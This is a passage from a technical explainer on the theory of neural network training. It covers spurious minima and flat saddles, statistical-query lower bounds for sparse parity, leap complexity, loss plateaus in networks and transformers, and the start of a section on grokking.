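Furman and colleagues proved that in tree tensor networks every minimum-norm local minimum is a global minimum, with zero loss. A setting of the weights is minimum-norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. For example, in the network uvx, u = 10 and v = 0.1 compute the same function as u = v = 1, but only the second setting is minimum-norm. The theorem gives some reason to doubt that spurious minima would make gradient descent fail on parity.

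The theorem requires a realisable target, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces it exactly. It also applies to the population loss, here the average squared error over all possible inputs, not to the loss on a finite sample.

The minimum-norm condition is less restrictive than it may seem. If training starts at a minimum-norm point and takes infinitely small steps, it stays at minimum-norm points. In the network uvx, this happens because u² − v² never changes. A penalty on large weights, common in practice, makes any imbalance between layers shrink exponentially.

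Without the condition, spurious minima can exist, and Furman and colleagues construct one in a tree with three branches. Even then, a continuous path leads from every non-optimal point to a lower loss without going uphill. But the path may begin with a long flat stretch, where gradient descent has no slope to follow. Other counterexamples show that the theorem can fail if the target is not realisable, the loss is not squared error or the network contains loops. The researchers verified the theorem in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

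The proof also shows where training might slow down. At every zero-gradient point that isn't a global minimum, the network is rank-deficient, meaning that some connections carry fewer independent signals than they could. If such a point has minimum norm, the unused capacity always provides a way to reduce the loss. Suppose this requires changing N connected nodes. Changing all N by a small amount t, in suitable directions, opens a new route through the network and changes its output by tᴺ times a pattern that reduces the error. If any of these nodes is left unchanged, the route stays closed and the output doesn't change. The loss therefore falls only in proportion to tᴺ, as it does near the origin for a chain of N weights.

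For parity, Furman and colleagues examined the point where every weight in the tree is ½. The network then gives "odd" and "even" the same score for every input. Each of the n/2 outermost nodes receives two bits and passes on the same numbers whatever those bits are. If one of these nodes keeps its weights, the output cannot depend on its two bits, and parity cannot be predicted better than chance without every bit. If the root keeps its weights, the two scores remain equal. So all n/2 outermost nodes and the root must change together before the loss can fall.

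Within a small distance d of this point, the loss falls by at most a constant times d^(n/2 + 1), so the point is a saddle of order at least n/2. For 32 bits, the exponent is 17. Furman and colleagues conjecture that the true order is n − 2, and numerical checks with 4 and 8 bits are consistent with this. If the conjecture is right, all n − 1 nodes would have to change together, and the saddle would be as flat as the one for a chain of n − 1 weights.

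Flat saddles are therefore a plausible but unproven cause of parity's difficulty. The bound describes the loss near one point and doesn't show that training gets close to that point or how long it would stay there. The random noise in SGD could help training escape, and Furman and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of that effect to future work. The lower bound also applies to the whole class of parities, where the learner doesn't know which bits matter, while this saddle point belongs to the parity of all n bits.

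### Why some targets are easier than others

The theorem about minima holds for every realisable target, whether or not gradient descent can learn it efficiently. So the absence of bad minima cannot explain why networks learn many practical tasks but fail on the worst cases. The same objection applies to any account of training that covers all targets, including the convergence proofs for very wide networks. A satisfactory explanation has to identify a property that distinguishes practical targets from worst-case ones.

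Saddle points are a better candidate than bad local minima for what stops gradient descent, because their flatness can depend on the target. If learning one part of a task immediately reduces the network's loss, only a few nodes may need to change together. Learning part of parity doesn't reduce the loss. Furman and colleagues conjecture that other hard targets create similarly flat saddles, but parity is the only one they worked out.

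It is uncertain how far this carries over to ordinary networks. In a tree, each input enters once and each intermediate result goes to a single node, whereas an ordinary layer sends every result to many neurons and a transformer can attend to the same token from many positions. Trees also have no ReLUs. Safran and Shamir's experiments also had a realisable target and a squared population loss, yet they produced spurious minima, so those conditions alone don't rule them out. Furman and colleagues suggest extending the theory to trees that can copy their signals, which would be equivalent to networks with a type of multiplying neuron.

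The population loss also leaves out unseen examples, which matter for learning algorithms because a memorised table could fail on them. The loss covers every possible input, so a network that reaches zero loss is right everywhere.

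## Which tasks are provably hard for gradient descent?

Sparse parity is provably hard for gradient descent because the gradient, averaged over many examples, is almost the same whichever bits determine the label. It therefore carries little information about which bits those are. The proof does not depend on the shape of the loss and applies to every architecture, but it does not cover every way of using the examples. Many targets are much easier than parity.

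### Why the gradient contains so little information

The argument is simplest if we write the bits as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. The parity of a set S of positions, written χ_S(x), is then the product of the bits at those positions. It equals +1 if an even number of those bits are −1, and −1 if an odd number are.

The correlation of two functions is the average of their product over all inputs. Any two different parities have correlation zero. For example, the product of x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₄ is x₃x₄, because x₁² and x₂² are both 1. This product is +1 for half of all inputs and −1 for the other half, so its average is zero. A learner that tests guesses by their accuracy therefore cannot tell one wrong guess from another (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*).

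Now take any fixed function h with values between −1 and 1. Because the parities are uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular axes, and Parseval's identity (the equivalent of Pythagoras's theorem for functions) limits how much h can correlate with all of them together:

Σ_S (E[h(x)χ_S(x)])² ≤ E[h(x)²] ≤ 1

Here E means the average over all inputs. With N candidate parities, the average squared correlation is at most 1/N, so a typical correlation is at most 1/√N.

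The gradient of the squared loss depends on such a correlation. For one weight w, the slope is

2E[f(x) ∂f/∂w] − 2E[y ∂f/∂w]

The first term does not contain the label y. The second is the correlation between the target parity and ∂f/∂w, which does not depend on the target at the start of training. So all but a few of the N possible targets give nearly the same gradient. In practice the gradient is an average over m examples, so it has a random error of about 1/√m. Detecting a correlation of 1/√N therefore takes roughly N examples.

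| For strings of 50 bits | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible parities | 19,600 | about 10 billion |
| Typical correlation with a fixed function, at most | 1/140 | about 1/100,000 |
| Examples needed to detect that correlation in an average | about 20,000 | about 10 billion |
| Noiseless examples that identify the right parity | 15 to 20 | 35 to 40 |

Kearns's statistical query (SQ) model turns this into a lower bound. Instead of seeing individual examples, the learner can ask for the average of any bounded function φ(x, y) over the data, and the answer may be wrong by up to τ. Since y is either +1 or −1, φ has the form a(x) + b(x)y, and its average depends on the target only through the correlation of b with the target. At most 1/τ² candidates can have a correlation larger than τ, because otherwise the squared correlations would sum to more than 1. For all the other candidates, the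 average of a(x) alone is an acceptable answer. This answer rules out at most 1/τ² candidates, so T queries can identify the target only if T/τ² is at least about N.

With τ = 0.1, each answer rules out at most 100 parities, so the learner needs about 196 queries for k = 3 but about 100 million for k = 10. For a fixed k, the number of parities grows in proportion to nᵏ.

*On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) points out that SQ bounds apply to gradient-based algorithms in general, because the gradient of any loss is an average of some function of x and y. The bounds hold for any depth, width or starting weights, provided the gradients are noisy averages. In experiments by Barak and colleagues, ordinary networks solved small cases in a number of steps not far above the SQ limit.

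The bound depends on the number of candidates, not on the complexity of any one parity. If the learner knows that k = 50, the only candidate is the parity of all the bits, and the bound disappears. The flat saddle point for that parity is therefore a separate obstacle.

### Enough information for other algorithms

Twenty random, noiseless examples usually contain enough information to identify the correct parity among the 19,600 candidates. A wrong parity agrees with a random example half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 20 examples, the expected number of wrong candidates left is about 0.02.

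Checking every candidate takes a long time when k is large, but Gaussian elimination avoids the search. In the original notation with 0s and 1s, each example is an equation modulo 2 whose unknowns are the entries of the mask of relevant positions. Slightly more than 50 random examples nearly always determine all 50 entries, whatever k is. Solving the equations takes on the order of 50³, or 125,000, elementary steps.

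Elimination works by adding equations together, which an SQ learner cannot do because it receives only averages. If some labels are wrong, the errors also spread with each addition, and the result soon becomes useless for long strings. Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe every algorithm needs n^Ω(k) steps to learn noisy sparse parity, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to k. Alekhnovich conjectured this in 2003, and several cryptographic schemes rely on it. So gradient descent's disadvantage against the best known algorithms is very large on noiseless parities but may be small on noisy ones.

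### Staircases and leaps

A target can contain the same product of bits as a parity and still be much easier to learn. In *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022), the main comparison is between these two functions of n bits:

x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Both depend on three unknown positions. The second takes several values, so its output is a number to predict and not a yes-or-no label.

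A neuron computes σ(w · x), where σ is a nonlinear function and w is the vector of the neuron's weights. The slope for its weight on x₂ depends on the correlation between the target and σ′(w · x)x₂. At first all the weights are small. The term x₁ in the second target gives the weight on x₁ a large slope, so that weight grows. Then σ′(w · x) varies with x₁, so σ′(w · x)x₂ contains a multiple of x₁x₂ and correlates with the target's second term. The weight on x₂ now grows too, which lets gradient descent learn the third term in the same way.

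For x₁x₂x₃ alone, none of the weights has a large gradient at the start. The gradient for the weight on x₁ comes only from the part of σ′(w · x) that contains x₂x₃, which is proportional to the product of the weights on x₂ and x₃. If each weight starts at about 1/√n, this product is about 1/n. As in the chain of three weights near its saddle point, none of the weights can grow quickly until the others have grown.

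In 2022, Abbe and colleagues defined a merged staircase as a function whose terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ qualifies, while x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because x₃x₄ adds two new variables at once. They proved that very wide two-layer networks that see each example once can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to n only if it is a merged staircase. The condition is nearly sufficient. Some merged staircases with special symmetries fail, but almost any change to their coefficients makes them learnable. Methods that only reweight fixed features need on the order of n³ examples for both functions above, so the staircase's advantage depends on feature learning.

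The same researchers extended this to other functions in *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023). For an ordering S₁, S₂, … of the sets of variables in the terms, they count the new variables in each term and take the largest count. The leap complexity L of the function is the smallest value that any ordering achieves:

L = min over orderings of max_i |S_i \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_(i−1))|

They conjecture that, ignoring logarithmic factors, SGD needs about n^(L−1) steps, or n steps if L = 1. The next table also ignores constant factors.

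| Target | Leap | Predicted steps | With n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | n | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | n² | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | n⁵ | 10 billion |

The product of six bits appears in all three targets. Adding one intermediate term to it reduces the predicted time by a factor of a million.

The conjecture assumes that the inputs are independent random bits or normally distributed numbers, that the number of relevant variables stays fixed as n grows, and that every step uses a new example. It also assumes a fully connected network whose starting weights favour no direction, and a squared-error loss. A few exceptional choices of coefficients may be harder. The proof covers only nested products of normally distributed inputs and a two-layer network with smooth neurons, trained one layer at a time, with limits on how far the weights can grow.

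An experiment with ordinary SGD was consistent with the wider claim. Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on 100-bit inputs. The target had four terms, which were the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant bits. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each leap. Training therefore moved from one saddle point to the next, as in the earlier example with two products, but here learning each term made the next one easier to find.

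Leap complexity measures only how hard it is to find the relevant variables. Abbe and colleagues describe a function that has a leap of 1 because its single-variable terms reveal all the relevant bits. The function also contains the parity of a known subset of those bits. If the subset is large, the parity may still be hard for the network to compute after it has found the bits.

### What changes when training reuses examples

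The leap conjecture applies to one-pass training, in which the network sees each example only once. Theorists have studied the effect of repeating examples mainly on single-index models, where the inputs are n independent, normally distributed numbers and the label depends on only one unknown direction u:

y = h(z), where z = u · x

The Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on play the same role here as the parities do for bits. They are uncorrelated with each other, and h is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The information exponent s is the lowest degree among those with nonzero weight. It is 1 for h(z) = z, 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z.

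A random starting direction has an overlap of only about 1/√n with u, and the signal that pulls a neuron towards u is proportional to the overlap raised to the power s − 1. Ben Arous and colleagues proved in 2021 that one-pass SGD therefore needs about n^(s−1) examples, or n if s is 1, apart from logarithmic factors (cited in Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024, *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*). A related bound of n^(s/2) applies to correlational statistical queries, which multiply the label by a function of x and average the result. Gradients of the squared loss are queries of this kind, so many researchers treated n^(s/2) as a limit on SGD.

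For binary labels, correlational queries are as good as any others, but for numerical labels they are weaker. For example, if y = z³ − 3z, the label is uncorrelated with z, but its cube is correlated with z, since the average of y³z is 324. Cubing the labels first would therefore lower the information exponent from 3 to 1.

SGD can do something similar by using an example twice. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* with one neuron that starts at w = 0, leaving out the part of the gradient that does not contain the label. The first step on an example (x, y) changes w by a multiple of yx. When the neuron receives the same x again, w · x is a multiple of y, say cy. The second step is therefore proportional to yσ′(cy)x, so the label has passed through the nonlinear function σ′. If σ′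 contains a squared term, the step contains y³. With a new example, w · x would contain the old label but not the new one, so the new label would not pass through σ′.

In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) proved that two steps on the same batch are enough to find the relevant directions for a broad class of targets. Their simulations of z³ − 3z used 5,000 inputs and 15,000 examples. After two steps on a repeated batch, the weights clearly overlapped with u, while one-pass training learned nothing. The theorem disproved a conjecture from the leap-complexity paper about how much repetition could help.

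Symmetric targets, where h(z) = h(−z), remained hard because every transformation of the label is also symmetric and so uncorrelated with z. Dandi and colleagues showed that no fixed number of steps on such batches finds the direction, however often training reuses those batches. Lee and colleagues let the number of steps grow with n and proved that a two-layer network can then learn any polynomial h to low test error from about n examples, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof uses specially chosen neurons and trains the layers separately.

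Damian and colleagues showed that the generative exponent g limits SQ algorithms on these models. It is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce, and it is at most 2 for every polynomial. When g is above 2, SQ algorithms that run in polynomial time need about n^(g/2) examples, and Damian and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that needs no more. Exhaustive search needs only about n examples, but takes far too long. There are smooth functions with every value of g, so some single-index models stay hard even when training reuses the data.

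*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that very noisy labels can create a large gap between what efficient algorithms and exhaustive search can achieve, even when a problem looks easy based on its generative exponent. The same mechanism can delay the stage at which different neurons learn different features of a target.

None of these transformations helps with parity, because the label y is either +1 or −1, and any function of such a y is a constant plus a multiple of y. For example, y² = 1 and y³ = y. Passing the label through σ′ therefore adds no new information.

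### Networks built to imitate other algorithms

SGD can nevertheless learn parities quickly on a specially constructed network. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *On the universality of deep learning* that for any efficient learning algorithm, one can construct a network that imitates it when trained by SGD. The network's size and the number of training steps are polynomial in n. A network constructed to imitate Gaussian elimination therefore learns parities.

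This does not contradict the SQ bound, because this SGD uses one example at a time. The gradient for a single example can contain all of that example's bits, which would be lost in an average over many examples. In the construction, some weights serve as the algorithm's memory, which SGD steps write to, and the rest of the network carries out the algorithm. It still works if small errors disturb the weights at every step, but not if each gradient is an average over a large batch of new examples. Memory also limits what a network can learn. Abbe and Sandon cite a theorem by Raz which implies that networks with far fewer than n²/log n connections cannot learn parities of arbitrary size from polynomially many examples. Their construction uses about n² connections.

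However, someone has to write the algorithm into the starting weights. Goel, Kakade and colleagues (2022) explain in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* why random starting weights would not produce it by chance. Abbe and Sandon's network encodes the algorithm as a circuit whose size grows with the running time, so the probability that random weights encode that circuit is exponentially small.

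Goel and colleagues avoided this by making the description short. Their network applies the same small set of weights repeatedly at every place on a grid, so a short program needs only a few weights, however long the strings are. Random starting weights therefore have a fixed, though tiny, chance of encoding a suitable program. The procedure restarts many times and keeps the network that does best on held-out examples. For parity, it takes polynomial time to find a program at least as good as Gaussian elimination.

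But gradient descent does not find the program there either. SGD changes only the memory layer, where it stores the training examples, and the learning rate for the weights that encode the program is zero. Random guessing finds the program instead. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are much too large for practical use. In ordinary training, by contrast, nobody supplies the algorithm in advance, and gradient descent changes all the weights to reduce the loss. The small transformers that learned to add by rotation acquired their waves this way. Abbe and Sandon see little practical reason to replace a general learning algorithm with their version of SGD. Their theorem mainly shows that nobody can prove a limit on SGD without restricting the network, its starting weights or the precision of the gradients.

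### From worst cases to real tasks

The SQ bound describes how hard it is to use averaged gradients to find which k of n uniformly random bits determine a parity. Ordinary training can easily do this for k = 3 and n = 50. The task becomes infeasible only as k grows, and even then, changing the input distribution or adding labels for the intermediate steps can make it easy. Modular addition of two given numbers involves no hidden subset, so the bound gives no reason to expect gradient descent to fail on it, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent succeeds either.

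In staircases, partial knowledge of the target already reduces the loss, which may be the property that Furman and colleagues expect of practical targets. The arithmetic heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models fit this description, since each one narrows down the answer on its own. However, this evidence comes from finished models and does not show the order in which training produced the heuristics.

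An induction head is harder to classify. It depends on a previous-token head, but that head may already be useful by itself, since two words usually predict the next one better than one. If so, training can reduce the loss by learning the previous-token head first. We cannot use the leap conjecture to confirm this because it assumes independent inputs, and the words of a text are far from independent.

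It is still an open question whether real tasks contain parity-like parts, though some data certainly do. In one common type of checksum, each bit is the parity of a fixed subset of the bits in a file, apart from a possible constant flip. A language model that never learned to predict such checksums would have almost the same average loss as one that did, because checksums make up so little of the training text. A low overall loss is therefore weak evidence that a task has no parity-like parts.

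## What happens while the loss stays flat?

A network that learns a sparse parity usually stays close to chance accuracy for most of training, then quickly becomes almost perfect. One explanation for the flat stretch is blind random search, in which noise from the examples pushes the weights around until they happen to land on a solution. The other is that the weights move steadily towards the solution from the start, but the loss does not show it until late. The evidence strongly favours steady progress for sparse parity, and it also favours steady progress for transformers, though there is much less theory for them.

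### Ordinary networks can learn parity

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, in which k bits (2, 3 or 4) determined the label. Six were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, which were either ReLUs or raised their input to the power k. Eight were single neurons with a nonlinear function, such as a zigzag or a sine wave, that let them represent a whole parity. The last multiplied together k linear functions of the input. Every training step used new examples, so there was no fixed training set to memorise.

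The researchers also varied the loss function, the type of starting weights and the batch size, from 1 to 1,024. In every combination, with at least one of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps. This is a lenient standard, though training was much more reliable with larger batches. Transformers, and two-layer networks with only k neurons, also learned the task, but needed batches of at least 16. The transformers also needed Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight.

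Random search could also explain these successes. There are only 27,405 ways to choose 4 bits out of 30, so a search that tried one random choice per step would usually succeed within 100,000 steps. The evidence against random search is how the training times vary.

### Evidence against random search

A random search over the weights would be far too slow. The chance that random weights come close to a solution shrinks exponentially with n, even if k is small, whereas the measured times grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent that increased with k. A random search over sets of k bits would be about fast enough, but nothing in the networks or their starting weights favours such sets.

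If training were a random search, some runs would succeed very early. When every step has the same small chance of success, about 1% of runs finish within a hundredth of the average time, or about 10,000 runs in a million. Barak and colleagues plotted the training times of a million runs, and none succeeded near the start.

They also trained repeatedly from the same starting weights with different examples. Training times from the same start were similar, while times from different starts varied widely. If noise in the examples drove a random search, changing the examples should make the times from one start vary widely too. The starting weights could instead fix the order in which a search tries the possible sets. But then some starts would lead the search to try the right set early, so the lack of early successes is evidence against this explanation too.

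More neurons should speed up a random search, since each could search separately. On 3-bit parities, Barak and colleagues varied the number of neurons from 1 to 3 million, with 1,000 runs at each size. Beyond a certain number of neurons, adding more didn't speed up training, though very slow runs became rarer.

The networks don't seem to be imitating an efficient algorithm such as Gaussian elimination. Networks with 100 neurons still learned 3-bit parities of 50 bits when 49% of the training labels were wrong, and elimination would be useless on such data.

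### How the gradient reveals the relevant bits

The SQ lower bound limits how much information an averaged gradient can contain about a parity, but a weak signal remains. Barak and colleagues illustrate this with a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. The input bits are +1 or −1, and the loss is −y times the neuron's output. The gradient can show which bits the parity depends on, even though one such neuron cannot compute the parity.

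The neuron is active when most of the bits are +1. The slope of the loss for the weight on bit i is therefore

−E[y x_i · A(x)]

where A(x) is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. If bit i is relevant, the label y already contains x_i, and multiplying by x_i again cancels it. This leaves the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits. If bit i is irrelevant, y x_i is a product of k + 1 bits.

The majority function, Maj(x), is +1 when most bits are +1, and −1 otherwise. Its correlation with a product of j bits is a Fourier coefficient of order j. Since A(x) = (1 + Maj(x))/2, the slope on a relevant bit has half the magnitude of a coefficient of order k − 1, and the slope on an irrelevant bit has half the magnitude of one of order k + 1.

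When k is much smaller than n, the coefficient of order k + 1 is the smaller of the two. In a string of 51 bits, for example, any single bit agrees with the majority 56% of the time, a correlation of 0.11. The majority's correlation with a product of three bits has a magnitude of only 0.0023. Relevant bits therefore have steeper slopes, and the difference is called the Fourier gap.

| Relevant bits among 51 | Slope on a relevant bit | Slope on an irrelevant bit | Examples needed to reduce the typical error to half the gap |
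|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | about 660 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | about 1.7 million |
| 6 | 0.00007 | 0.000008 | about 470 million |

If the error in every slope is less than half the gap, the k steepest slopes belong to the relevant bits. Getting all 51 slopes right at once takes several times as many examples as the last column shows. The number of examples grows roughly as n^(k−1), and the gradient has n slopes to estimate, so the method is consistent with the SQ bound.

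The table leaves out odd values of k because the majority function's even-order coefficients are all zero. For odd k, the neuron needs a bias, a constant added to its input, to break the symmetry.

Barak and colleagues used the Fourier gap to prove that SGD can train a two-layer ReLU network on any parity with an even number of relevant bits, provided n is odd and large enough. The proof needs a special setup in which all first-layer weights start at +1 or −1, the neurons come in pairs that cancel each other's output, and each batch contains on the order of nᵏ examples. With batches that large, a single step finds the relevant bits. That step also includes a penalty on large weights strong enough to erase the starting weights, leaving only the gradient.

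About one neuron in 2^(k−1) starts with the same sign on all the relevant bits. After the first step, its input is close to a count of those bits. The rest of training is a convex problem because it changes only the output layer. That layer combines several of these counting neurons, each with a different threshold, to compute whether the count is odd or even.

The proof shows that the starting gradient contains enough information to find the relevant bits. But it cannot explain a long plateau, because its first layer learns everything in one step.

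### Why steady growth looks sudden

To explain the plateau, Barak and colleagues analysed a network that divides the input into k blocks, each containing one relevant bit. It computes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums together. With the same loss as before, the average gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight. For a relevant weight, it depends only on the relevant weights in the other blocks. If all the relevant weights start at the same positive value u and the steps are infinitely small, then

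du/dt = u^(k−1)

For k = 3 and u(0) = 1, the solution is u = 1/(1 − t). The weight grows slowly at first, then ever faster, and becomes infinite at t = 1 because this loss has no lowest value.

Suppose each block has 100 inputs and every weight starts at 1. The relevant bit contributes only 1 in size at first. The other 99 weights never change, and their contributions add up to a sum of 99 random +1s and −1s, typically about 10 in size, so this noise is usually larger than the signal. The signal matches the typical noise when u = 10, at t = 0.9, which is 90% of the way to the blow-up time. The table shows the accuracy at different times, assuming the noise is normally distributed.

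| Share of the time to blow-up | Relevant weight u | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 80% | 5 | 52.8% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |
| 97% | 33 | 99.9% |

Multiplying the blocks hides the progress further. Halfway to the blow-up, each block's sum has the right sign 58% of the time. But the answer is wrong whenever an odd number of blocks have the wrong sign, so the network is right only 50.2% of the time.

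The plateau takes up a larger share of the time as k grows. With four blocks of 100 inputs, the signal matches the noise only after 99% of the time to blow-up has passed, and with five blocks, after 99.9%. Barak and colleagues proved that for any k of 3 or more, the share of time the network spends with an error above 49% approaches 100% as the blocks get longer. The slow start has the same cause as the flat saddle point of a chain of weights.

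Barak and colleagues looked for hidden progress in ordinary networks by tracking the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. Random steps with no preferred direction make this distance grow with the square root of time, while steady movement in one direction makes it grow in proportion to time. On parity, the movement was clearly distinguishable from a random walk while the loss was still flat. The loss fell only once the relevant weights had become larger than all the irrelevant ones.

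The weights' movement is a progress measure, a quantity computed from the weights or activations that changes steadily while the loss is flat. A progress measure alone is weak evidence, because even a search through a fixed list has one, namely the number of sets already tried. The weights' movement is more informative because it fits the mechanism that the gradient calculations predict.

Some networks learned parity without a plateau. With 1,000 neurons that raise their input to the power k, the error fell steadily from the start, and fell faster with more neurons or larger batches. ReLU networks had plateaus at every batch size. Barak and colleagues do not explain this difference, but it means the length of a plateau depends on the network as well as the task.

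### Small batches, ordinary starting weights and longer strings

In the experiments, networks learned parity even when they trained on one example per step, and also when their starting weights were drawn from uniform or normal distributions. The theorem about ReLU networks covers neither case. Extending it to other starting weights would require lower bounds on the Fourier coefficients of functions other than majority, and mathematicians know little about them.

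Barak and colleagues therefore calculated some of these coefficients directly for strings of 15 bits, using all 32,768 possible inputs. With uniform or normal starting weights, the Fourier gap was often comparable to that of the majority function. In a single sine neuron, the gap also tended to grow during training, which the theory does not predict.

The paper's only proof for small batches covers the product network. It allows any batch size, but requires a specially adjusted learning rate and starting weights of +1 or −1. The product of the relevant starting weights must also be positive, which is true half the time. The proof's bound on the number of steps is also loose. For 30 bits and k = 3, it allows more than 17 million steps before counting logarithmic factors, while successful runs in the main experiments took at most 100,000.

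Later proofs have removed some of these restrictions but kept others. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) covers batches of one example, but its result is for the parity of all the bits and requires starting weights very close to +1 or −1. With enough such neurons, a weighted sum of their outputs can separate odd from even before any training, so the first layer doesn't need to learn anything. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) also starts from weights of +1 or −1, and its version of SGD uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. *Complexity Matters* (2024) again uses one step on a large batch, after which the first layer is frozen. None of these results covers plain SGD with small batches and ordinary starting weights, although that combination works in experiments.

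In the experiments, the typical training time at first grows as a fixed power of n, but beyond a certain string length the power itself increases. Training times for short strings are therefore a poor basis for predicting those for long ones. Barak and colleagues suspect that the power increases because the weights move before SGD has collected enough examples to identify the relevant bits. Each new gradient is then computed at a slightly different point, where the signal may be different. Keeping the weights fixed until enough data had accumulated would be closer to the theory. But movement can also help, as the growing gap in the sine neuron shows, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

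### Transformers learn where to attend

The loss of transformers also plateaus on many small tasks. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) mainly studies a moving-window sum. The input is a list of 16 numbers. The first output repeats the first number, and every later output is the sum of the current number and the one before it, modulo 17. A list starting 3, 5, 15 gives outputs starting 3, 8, 3. The main model had one layer and one attention head, and every training step used new examples.

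During the plateau, the transformer had already learned to copy the first number, but it failed on most of the rest. If it had only guessed the other outputs, its accuracy would have been about 12%. Gopalani and Hu found partial solutions in other tasks too. In multi-digit addition, the transformer first learned the leading digit of the sum, which is the final carry and can only be 0 or 1. When it had to rearrange a list in a given order, it first produced the right numbers in the wrong order. So a flat loss can mean that the model has learned the easy part of a task but not yet the hard part.

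The outputs also became repetitive. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of outputs matched the next one. The vectors representing different output positions also came to point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Neither pattern was present at the start, so training must have created them. When Gopalani and Hu set a task whose correct output was one number repeated, the loss had no noticeable plateau. This suggests that repetition appears first because it is easy to learn.

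The same patterns appear early in the training of language models. In four Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the similarity started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. At that stage, many of their outputs consisted of one repeated token.

Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that went to the positions needed for each output of the moving-window sum. Between steps 50 and 150, this share rose noticeably while the loss hardly fell, and it eventually reached about 0.8.

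To test whether attention was holding back learning, researchers changed the attention by hand during training. When they multiplied the attention at the right positions by 10 from the first step, the network learned sooner, and the similarity peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 instead prolonged both the plateau and the repetition.

They also copied the attention mechanism from a fully trained network, froze it, and trained the other layers from scratch. The network then learned quickly, with no significant plateau. Some improvement is unsurprising, since correct attention gives the network part of the answer. It is more revealing that the plateau remained when they instead copied the trained layer of neurons or the trained representations of the tokens.

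*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same bottleneck in a task made of sparse parities. A one-layer transformer received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each the parity of three of the first 16. The loss fell in sharp steps, and at each step the model learned one output. In the step the researchers examined most closely, two attention heads went from attending almost evenly across the bits to concentrating on the relevant ones. When the researchers biased attention towards the relevant bits, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately.

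The word "randomly" in that paper's title refers to how the timing varies from seed to seed. This variation is not evidence of random search, since Barak and colleagues also found that training times depend heavily on the starting weights.

It is less clear why attention takes so long to form. One possible cause is softmax, the function that makes attention weights positive and sum to one, because it can produce very small gradients. Gopalani and Hu removed softmax from their main model and still found a plateau, though a shorter one. Softmax may therefore lengthen plateaus, but it cannot be their only cause.

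*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) offers a partial answer using a simple task. A network must decide whether a string contains one particular symbol, without being told which. It has a single attention head and an output weight for each symbol. If all the output weights are equal, shifting attention from one symbol to another doesn't change the output, so the gradient for attention is zero. Attention can start to learn only when the output weights differ.

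Unequal output weights are not enough if they are unrelated to the target. Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that if attention starts uniform and takes the first step, no later training of the output layer can make up for that step on every possible target symbol, whatever the starting output weights. But if the output layer takes one step first, a single attention step followed by more training of the output layer is enough.

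Barak and colleagues observed a similar dependence between layers. In a network whose neurons square their input, the first layer's average gradient on a 4-bit parity is zero if that layer is trained alone. When they trained all the layers together, the later layers made the first layer's gradient informative, and all their three-layer networks learned the task within 20,000 steps.

It is uncertain how far the result about attention extends to ordinary training, which changes all the layers together, because the proof trains them one at a time. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) warns that freezing parts of a network to impose separate stages can hide how its attention heads develop together. Gopalani and Hu's experiments also raise a difficulty. If attention were delayed only because the layers after it had not yet learned, copying in a trained layer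 of neurons should have shortened the plateau considerably, but it did not. But that test is not decisive, because other parts of the network between attention and the output still had to learn from scratch.

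## Why do some networks memorise first and generalise much later?

Grokking is generalisation that occurs long after a network has fitted its training examples. It happens mainly when training repeats a small set of examples, which the network can memorise completely. Accuracy on unseen examples may stay near chance for thousands of steps before it rises to nearly 100%. The best-supported explanation is that a network memorises quickly, but memorising requires larger weights than a general procedure would, and training keeps changing the weights after the examples fit. This explanation is incomplete because some networks grok without any penalty on large weights.

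### The delay grows as the data shrink

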